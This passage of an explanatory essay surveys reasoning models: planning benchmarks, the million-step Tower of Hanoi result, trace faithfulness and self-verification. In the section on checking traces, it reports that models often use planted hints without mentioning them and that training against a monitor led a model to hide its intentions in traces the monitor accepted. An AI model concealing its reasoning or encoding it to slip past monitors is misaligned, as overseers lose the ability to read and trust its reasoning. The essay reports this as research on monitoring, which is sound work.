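Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If these key tokens each carry a 1% risk of error and the others a risk of 0.001%, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried a 1% risk. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. That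 is plausible for an essay that depends on a few decisions, but much less so for a calculation in which every step matters. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

Backtracking allows longer answers to the extent that a model repairs its mistakes. If it repairs a fraction r of them, e falls to e(1 − r), and the answer can be 1/(1 − r) times as long with the same chance of success. Repairing 99% of mistakes would allow answers 100 times as long, while repairing 23% would allow answers only about 30% longer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as models without reasoning training. However, their recovery rate on a set of visual puzzles was only 23%, and the models without reasoning training recovered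 more often on a logic test called LogiQA2.

### A million steps without a mistake

Voting at every step can achieve far more than self-repair. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575.

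Their system makes a separate series of calls to the model for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results. A program discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, since these tend to contain more errors, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p and, in the worst case, that all wrong replies agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

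1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p, the chance that a single reply is correct, is 99.9%, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is practically zero when the first reply decides each move (k = 1). It rises to about 35% when the winning answer must lead by two votes, and to 99.9% when it must lead by three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues' system made every move correctly with a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

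Voting worked because different replies to the same prompt rarely contained the same error. In a trial that ran 10,000 positions twice, none had an error both times. Some positions were much harder than others, though, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

Voting on long answers is much less effective. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote barely increased the number of additions a model could do in one reply. This may be because long replies rarely agree on every step, which is why the cost in Meyerson and colleagues' formula grows exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers.

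The million-step result shows that a system that includes a next-token predictor can produce a very long answer with no mistakes and no verifier. It doesn't show that the model can plan, because the researchers divided the task into moves and supplied the strategy, which most problems don't come with.

LeCun would replace next-token prediction instead of correcting its errors. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he calls chain of thought a "very, very inefficient" way to approach reasoning, which he thinks consists of internal simulation. His proposed system would learn a world model from video and other sensory data, use it to predict the results of possible actions, and choose actions that lead to the goal. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* gives V-JEPA 2, a video model from June 2025, as a technical example, and Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised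 over $1 billion. Errors could still compound in a learned world model, since a long plan depends on many predictions in a row and each may be wrong.

### Planning tests up to o1

Planning is a good test of learned deliberation because a program can check every plan and researchers can make the problems as long or unfamiliar as they like. PlanBench, a set of tests from Kambhampati's group, includes 600 Blocksworld problems that have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 actions to solve. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the best model of the GPT-4 generation, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. GPT-4 itself solved about 35%.

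The group also disguised the problems by giving the actions and facts unrelated names. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the formal structure. But the same models each solved less than 5% of the disguised problems, which suggests that they had relied heavily on familiar words.

Without a verifier, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better than earlier models. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the researchers used random strings as names, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved none. It solved 94% of a set of delivery problems, but only 52% after the researchers disguised them.

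Longer problems remained difficult. Without a verifier, o1-preview's success rate fell from 97.8% on the easier Blocksworld set to 23.6% on the hard set, where every problem needs at least 20 actions. Most of the hard problems it solved needed fewer than 28. A constant risk of error per action can't explain so large a drop. Even if every problem in the easier set had needed only two actions, a 97.8% success rate would imply about 64% on 40-action problems. The risk per action must therefore have risen as the problems grew, probably because the model had more blocks to keep track of and more wrong actions to choose from.

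Valmeekam and colleagues then made 100 of the easier problems impossible by adding a requirement that contradicted the rest of the goal. o1-preview correctly identified 27% of these as unsolvable. It returned an empty plan without explanation for another 19%, and a full plan that couldn't work for the remaining 54%. With random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

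A model that doesn't search every state has to find an argument that no plan exists, and a plan validator can't check that argument because there is no plan to run. In these problems the argument was often short, for example that a block can't sit directly on two others. The result is therefore evidence of a weakness in o1-preview more than evidence that learned deliberation can't handle impossible goals.

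### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on longer problems came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size, using simulators to check each move. Models without reasoning training did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones.

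Two findings seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the reasoning traces got shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. And when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, performance did not improve.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, objected to the design of the experiments. One objection, about the River Crossing puzzle, was clearly right. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's team had counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. The team later removed those cases but pointed out that the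 models had mostly failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen also argued that Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight. An eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replied that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quoted one that did. Stopping early can't explain the typical eight-disk failure, in which the first illegal move came at around move 40.

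In a small preliminary test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one. This shows that the models could reproduce the algorithm, but because the algorithm is a standard textbook example, the test doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves or that they could carry out its steps.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On River Crossing, they used only solvable cases, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the difficulty of this puzzle did not come from the length of the solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, they removed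 any problem with answer length by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also concluded that token limits were not the main obstacle on the Tower of Hanoi.

Meyerson and colleagues then got a small model to solve the same puzzle with 20 disks by supplying the strategy and starting afresh at every move. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. At one error per thousand moves, a model would complete 255 moves about 77% of the time even without voting. Apple's team had also given models the strategy, but asked for the whole solution in one reply. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for short replies, but kept close to Apple's original prompts, which explain only the rules. These experiments used different models, so the comparison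 isn't exact, but it suggests that models carry out a known strategy more reliably in small pieces than in one long reply.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed them on a quirk in the training of the models Apple tested, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no test results. A training quirk would not make the measurements wrong, but it would undermine the conclusion that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. Later planning results also count against that conclusion.

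### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) make the most thorough comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since extended it to models from 2026. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and the control of a lift, and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The 360 tasks are far harder than those in PlanBench. Some have hundreds of blocks, and conventional planners solved some with plans of more than 1,000 steps.

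Each model received the task in PDDL with two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the result. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They included Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA, a common baseline. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings and ran the models again.

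| System | Type | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 | 142 |
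| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

This is a large improvement since 2024, when o1-preview failed most Blocksworld problems that needed 20 actions. Several of the models' valid plans were longer than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729. If a model had a constant 1% risk of error per step, its chance of writing a plan that long without an error would be about one in 35 million.

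Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead is small and depends on the mix of problems. The model did especially well where a plan repeats similar actions. For example, it solved 44 of the 45 tasks that involve making and serving sandwiches, while the best planner solved 31. But on tasks involving planetary rovers, it solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Choosing the best of the three planners for each kind of problem would have solved 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, though making that choice with hindsight gives the planners an advantage.

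A model might still recognise a problem by its structure when the names are random. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces and found that it often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains, but never the remaining four. Random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group of four, though the drop should have been much larger in the unrecognised group if recognition explained the model's success. The traces are imperfect evidence, since a model could use a resemblance without mentioning it, but recognising famous puzzles isn't the whole explanation.

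Gemini 3.1 Pro needed more reasoning with the random names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The planners typically solve a task within seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. A classical planner is still the obvious first choice for a company that already has its problem in PDDL.

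The scores measure how often a model can find a plan, not how far people can trust its answers. VAL discarded the invalid plans, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks.

The comparison also accepts any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

### Retrieval or reasoning

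Kambhampati attributes this mixture of success and failure to approximate retrieval. In 2024, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary language models but described o1 as closer to an approximate reasoner. By 2026, Kambhampati was also applying it to reasoning models. According to Quanta Magazine, he places what these models do between pattern matching and reasoning, but nearer to pattern matching.

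On this view, a reasoning model has absorbed a very large number of worked solutions, and the tokens it writes help it retrieve further pieces of them, which it stitches together. It usually hasn't learned the general algorithm, so it should do well on problems that resemble its training examples and fail on problems that are too long or too unfamiliar. Kambhampati calls this limit the "inference horizon" and thinks Apple's experiments exposed it.

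The older results fit this well. o1-preview's score on small Blocksworld problems fell from 97.8% to 37.3% when random strings replaced the names, although the problems were otherwise the same. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models that could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but often only four in River Crossing. They suggest that larger examples of River Crossing may be rare on the web. Quanta Magazine describes Santa Fe Institute research in which reasoning models did well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts.

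Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are harder to explain this way, because replacing names with random ones lowered its score by less than 6% on newly generated tasks. Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieves methods by their structure rather than by familiar words. For example, it often solves Blocksworld with the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. But if "approximate retrieval" includes applying such a method correctly to hundreds of new blocks, models that rely on it won't necessarily fail on new problems.

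A better test would use kinds of problem invented after a model's training ended, with rules unlike those of any published puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks, but in domains that were already public. If models did much worse on new rules than on familiar ones of similar difficulty, that would support Kambhampati's view. Similar scores would be strong evidence that the models have learned something more general.

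## Is the written reasoning a record that can be checked?

Most questions that people ask a reasoning model have no plan validator or answer key. If the model's reasoning trace were a record of how it reached its answer, people could still check the answer by going through the trace line by line. A doctor, for example, could check a diagnosis this way when no program can verify it.

A trace is valid if each step follows from the facts given and the steps before it. It is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. These two properties are easy to confuse.

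Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues warn in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026) that reading traces as a model's thoughts creates false confidence. They ask whether the trace leads logically to the answer or only makes the model more likely to produce it. This is hard to test when traces are written in ordinary language, because a trace from a model like DeepSeek-R1 can run to many pages of ambiguous text. The same group therefore ran experiments with traces that a program could check.

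### Correct answers after meaningless traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a record of an A* search and the route it found, the kind of data used to train Searchformer. They also wrote a validator that replays a search record and rejects it if, for example, the search explores a wall.

A model that had learned A* would write a valid search whenever it found a route. One model, trained on cave-like mazes, found a route through 56.2% of new ones, but only 81.1% of those routes came after a valid search. Another model did worse on problems that needed longer searches than any in its training data, and on those needing the longest searches, barely half of its correct routes came after a valid search.

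The researchers then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the search record of a different maze. On mazes without loops, a model trained only on routes solved 10.0%, one trained on the correct records solved 79.9%, and one trained on the shuffled records solved 83.3%. On the cave-like mazes, shuffling raised the score from 56.2% to 89.1%. The models trained on shuffled data never wrote a valid search record.

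Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces valid either. It raised the score of the model trained on correct cave-maze traces to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes that came after a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

These results show that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They don't show that models fail to use good traces, because a model trained on shuffled traces couldn't benefit from their content. The main models also had only about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from an existing model with eight billion parameters, which is still far smaller than a frontier model.

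### Computing over dots

The simplest meaningless trace is a row of dots. Dots did little for the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use them, but only with training designed for the purpose. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found that two very large open models could use meaningless tokens without such training. The models had to answer at once, with either nothing or a row of these tokens (dots, or numbers counting up) between the question and the answer.

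| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Several variables defined in a chain | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Brauer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that also found the effect in a closed model, Gemini 3 Pro. Adding 300 counting tokens raised its score from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. But another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

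The dots themselves carry no result forward, but the model keeps the internal values it calculated at each dot and can use them at later positions. The dots therefore let it do more work in parallel. They add no layers, so they can't replace a long chain of dependent steps.

Brauer and colleagues examined what the models were computing by converting the internal values at each dot into the tokens they most resembled. When a model added two facts, the first usually appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, the two facts were still there but the sum was missing.

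The researchers also replaced the internal values at the dots with values from a similar question. This moved that question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, so the model was using what it had stored there. They recovered the intermediate results in 82–94% of cases by using a language model to interpret the decoded tokens. Reading a model's internal values can reveal reasoning that is missing from the text, at least on tasks with a few clear intermediate results. But users of commercial models don't have access to these values.

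### Idle steps and unmentioned hints

Ordinary traces also contain some text that has little or no effect on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step affects the answer in eleven models, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of these two changes in confidence. If changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 50% in the first test and from 40% to 20% in the second, the step scores (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.

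On the MATH competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, scored 0.005 or less, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these low-scoring steps appeared to be self-checks. In one example, the researchers introduced errors before a correct self-check. The model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer, so the words "let me verify" would have misled a reader.

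A trace can also leave out something that affected the answer. In a 2025 study, Anthropic planted hints in questions and checked whether the traces of full-size reasoning models mentioned them. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often used a hint without mentioning it. They mentioned it less than 20% of the time in many settings, but much more often in others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, with only one type of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training.

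Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an incomplete trace isn't necessarily unfaithful. They first repeated the usual test on three models with three to eight billion parameters, using hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

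They then sampled many traces for each question. With 16 traces from one of the models, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was nearly 90%. More samples barely helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares. Some traces that didn't mention a hint still affected the answer, because replacing them with an ellipsis changed it.

This is a fair defence of traces as evidence for researchers, who can sample many of them, but it is less helpful to someone with a single trace. If that trace doesn't mention the professor, the reader has no way to tell that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

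Researchers told Quanta Magazine that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest commercial models. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces.

### When the text has to do the work

The best argument for treating a reasoning trace as a record is that a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation. So on a long enough task, a model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

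When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a 120-billion-parameter model's traces, accuracy on MATH barely fell, but removing the highest-scoring steps reduced it quickly. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that deleting everything except numbers and symbols from the chains of thought had little effect on performance. The model needed the intermediate results, but most of the text around them was unnecessary.

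This is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its traces. Brauer and colleagues cite research which found that a model struggles to evade a monitor without significant help when the task requires it to use its trace. A monitor should be able to see more of the computation on harder tasks.

But this argument shows only that the text must carry information, not that the information is in plain English. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as the state that a process carries from one pass to the next, and advises against interpreting them by their ordinary meaning. In principle, a model could use a harmless-looking phrase as a code. Training can also make this kind of concealment more likely. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which strong training against a monitor led a model to hide its intentions in traces that the monitor accepted.

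A program can sometimes predict whether a model's answer is correct without reading the model's reasoning. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked how uncertain five small models were at each token. They used the pattern to predict whether the final answer was correct, scoring up to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such predictions could help people decide which answers to check first, but they can't show what is wrong with an answer.

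### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some researchers want models to do their intermediate reasoning without words. In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After a forward pass, an ordinary model chooses one token and discards the rest of its final internal state. Coconut skips that choice and feeds the whole state back in as the next input. It can do this several times before returning to text.

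Passing on the internal state instead of a token carries much more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while the internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. Unlike a row of dots, this method also adds sequential steps, because each pass starts from the result of the previous one. The looped transformers described earlier have a similar advantage.

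*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* tested special tokens that each store a whole number in a hidden form. These tokens did better than a written chain of thought at multiplying five-digit numbers, but worse on another kind of problem that involved larger numbers.

If reasoning of this kind became standard, people would have no steps to read, and researchers would have to rely on decoding internal values. Nobody has shown that such decoding works for long, open-ended reasoning.

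### Turning steps into something a program can check

Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism, because a tool call, such as code the model writes for a computer to run, must have a meaning outside the model. Several recent systems are designed to give ordinary reasoning steps this kind of meaning too.

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a finished trace into a small formal language. Each step becomes a change to a list of variables, together with a claim and the earlier claims that it depends on. Suppose that a robot has to cross a grid without entering square (3, 6), and that step 7 of the trace reads "The robot is at (3, 4) facing north, so moving forward takes it to (3, 5)." In simplified form, VeryTrace might turn this into:

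```
COMPUTE   position = [position[0], position[1] + 1]
premises  step_6
update    position = [3, 5]
```

The system then handles the step as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Lists the facts and rules in the problem, including the forbidden square | Language model |
| Translation | Turns the sentence into the formal step above | Language model |
| Structure | Confirms that step 6 comes before step 7 | Program |
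| Computation | Calculates the new position from (3, 4) and compares it with (3, 5) | Program |
| Constraints | Checks that (3, 5) is not the forbidden square | Program |
| Deduction | Judges whether step 6 was right that a robot facing east faces north after turning left | Language model |
| Conclusion | Judges whether the final answer follows from all the claims | Language model |

The model that lists the rules doesn't see the trace, so it can't leave out a rule just because the trace breaks it. If a check fails, VeryTrace reports the faulty step and requests a new trace.

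This raised an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model's success rate on 300 robot-planning tasks from 60% to 89%, and its score on the 2025 AIME from 25 to 27 problems out of 30. Replacing the deterministic checks with a language model's judgement brought the AIME score back to 25, though a difference of two problems could easily be chance.

VeryTrace is not a sound verifier. When Zhong and colleagues tested it separately on school-level math, it accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. Translation is one possible source of error. If the translation has the robot facing north when it is facing east, the program will still confirm the arithmetic of a move north. The program did 81% of the computation checks on AIME but only 3% on a test about family relationships, where language models judged almost everything. If the trace keeps failing, VeryTrace eventually returns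 the latest answer without having checked it.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, check a model's reasoning while it is still writing. The model writes a step in English and then a short program that tests it, often with the logic solver Z3. A computer runs the program and inserts the result into the text before the model continues. In one example, Alice scores higher than Bob, Charlie scores lower than Alice, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. A model concludes that Diana scores higher than Bob. A solver can refute this with a counterexample, such as scores of 4 for Alice, 3 for Bob, 2 for Diana and 1 for Charlie.

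The solver is deterministic, but the language model writes its input and interprets its output. One problem in the study asked for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10. The model proposed 81, which isn't a cube, and its program printed "DISPROVED". The model then wrote that on closer inspection the check had confirmed 81. The equation in the program had little to do with the question, so the correct rejection was partly luck.

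The method still made models more accurate. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% across six benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for one trained on the same problems without formal checks. But the solver guarantees only its answer to the query it receives, and the model can ignore that answer, so Cao and colleagues overstate their result when they say the system guarantees the correctness of each step.

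*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the verifier more control. When a planning model writes a word such as "wait", the system pauses it and has it write out the plan that its reasoning implies so far. A PDDL validator checks that plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the system adds an error message to the trace and lets the model continue. If the plan is valid, the system stops the model and returns the plan. This prevents a failure the researchers observed, in which a model finds a valid plan and then replaces it with an invalid one.

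### A valid argument or a faithful report

SafeInferCom's guarantee doesn't depend on whether the model's written reasoning matches its internal reasoning. As in an LLM-Modulo loop, the system returns exactly the plan that the validator checked, even if the model internally represented a different one.

In mathematics, a proof can be valid without showing how anyone found it. The published solution to the windmill problem is a good proof but a poor record of its discovery. Conversely, a reasoning trace might report exactly what a model did and still be a bad argument, for example if it multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408 through two errors that cancel.

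A verifier checks only whether an argument is valid, so it could accept a proof whether the model used filler dots, reasoned in hidden states or made a lucky guess. A doctor can likewise check whether the written argument supports a diagnosis, whatever happened inside the model. But this works only if the argument is complete enough to check, and a persuasive trace often isn't.

Faithfulness matters when the question is about the model itself. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so they can trust these systems. An employer may want to know whether an applicant's name influenced a model's recommendation, and a developer may want to know whether an agent behaved well only because it recognised it was being tested. A valid argument for the recommendation or the action would answer neither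 question.

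## Can a model reliably check its own work?

Reasoning models write far more arguments than experts have time to read, so an obvious idea is to have a model check them, either the one that wrote them or another. Checking also looks easier than solving. In graph colouring, for example, each point in a network must get one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may require trying a huge number of combinations, while checking one only requires looking at each link once.

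Even when a problem has a fast checking procedure, a language model may not carry it out when a prompt asks whether an answer is right. The accuracy of its verdict depends on what it learned in training. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue that if models mostly do approximate retrieval, the formal difficulty of a task should make little difference to their performance. When a model reviews its own wrong answer, the misunderstanding that produced the answer may also still be present.

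### The first experiments

By 2023, several papers had reported that models improved their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the best-known gains depended on an answer key. The program stopped the review as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's score on the GSM8K word problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide whether to change its answer without the key, its score fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89% after two. Debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

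Stechly and colleagues compared GPT-4's self-criticism with a sound verifier on 100 problems of each kind, allowing up to 15 rounds. The last two columns come from separate tests of GPT-4 as a judge.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier says right or wrong | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
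| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-checking helped on ordinary Blocksworld but hurt on the other tasks tested, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then wrote worse ones. On graph colouring, its approval was not evidence that a colouring was right. It accepted 30 of 500 colourings, and only five of those (17%) were right, compared with 24% of the whole set. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

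The soundness of the verifier mattered more than the feedback. When the researchers gave no feedback, asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times and had the sound verifier pick out a correct answer, scores on all four tasks were higher than with right-or-wrong feedback. Detailed feedback clearly helped only on Blocksworld, where pointing out the first error raised the score to 87%.

### Newer models as judges

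Models have become much better at checking their work since these results. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a 2026 method in which a model looks for the first faulty step in its own reasoning and starts again from there. Models using it corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and changed 3.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, the method would help a model that starts below about 73% accuracy and hurt one that starts above it. A model that starts at 50% would gain about three points, and one that starts at 90% would lose more than two.

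Models do best as judges of short programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often reject correct code, especially when the prompt also asks them to explain the problem and fix it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. In one review, Claude Haiku traced a greatest common divisor function with the inputs 35 and 21, showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same two numbers, and corrected the faulty line.

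Some of the improvement came from fixing the benchmark. With the explain-and-fix prompt, models in the original study rejected 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. The newer models rejected 20.3% under the same scoring, but only 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels. The original checking code never ran the tests for one of the three sets of programs, so some of the "correct" programs that models rejected had bugs. Models can evidently catch mistakes that experts missed, and they also did so in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a human review then found errors in 42%.

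Models make more errors when checking harder code. Farrag cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) looks at why 14 models missed violations of properties such as memory safety. In 44% of the cases, they had not considered the unusual input or program path that causes the violation, whereas a sound verifier has to cover every such path.

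Training can make models better judges. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five without running any of them. Writing out reasoning before the verdict helped small models little but was essential for a 14-billion-parameter model, especially when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to judge than short programs, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) calls checking them one of the main bottlenecks in using models for research mathematics. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared 20 models' marks with those of two experts. The experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the right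 verdict on 88% of Olympiad-style proofs, but got both the verdict and the location of the first error right on only 72%. With evidence from a formal proof system, these figures rose to 94% and 81%. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote these proofs, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

High accuracy can also come from superficial clues. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that marks a proof wrong if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise marks it right only if the text contains three hyphens in a row. The rule judged 65% of the proofs in one test set correctly and beat GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and the better models happened to separate sections with hyphens. When the researchers used reinforcement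 learning to train a model to judge proofs, the share of its accepted proofs that were right rose from 23% to 54%. That share barely changed on problems where they could check the final answer, so they suspect that the model had mostly learned to recognise badly written proofs.

A problem that asks for a proof of a false statement can also mislead a judge. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), nearly every frontier judge gave 0.9 out of 1 to invented proofs of a false statement. On another problem, judges marked down solvers that correctly noticed that half of the statement was false.

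### How far to trust an accepted answer

Suppose that a generator's answers are right with probability p, and that a verifier accepts a fraction a of the wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of the right ones. Right answers then pass with probability p(1 − b) and wrong ones with probability (1 − p)a, so an accepted answer is right with probability

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

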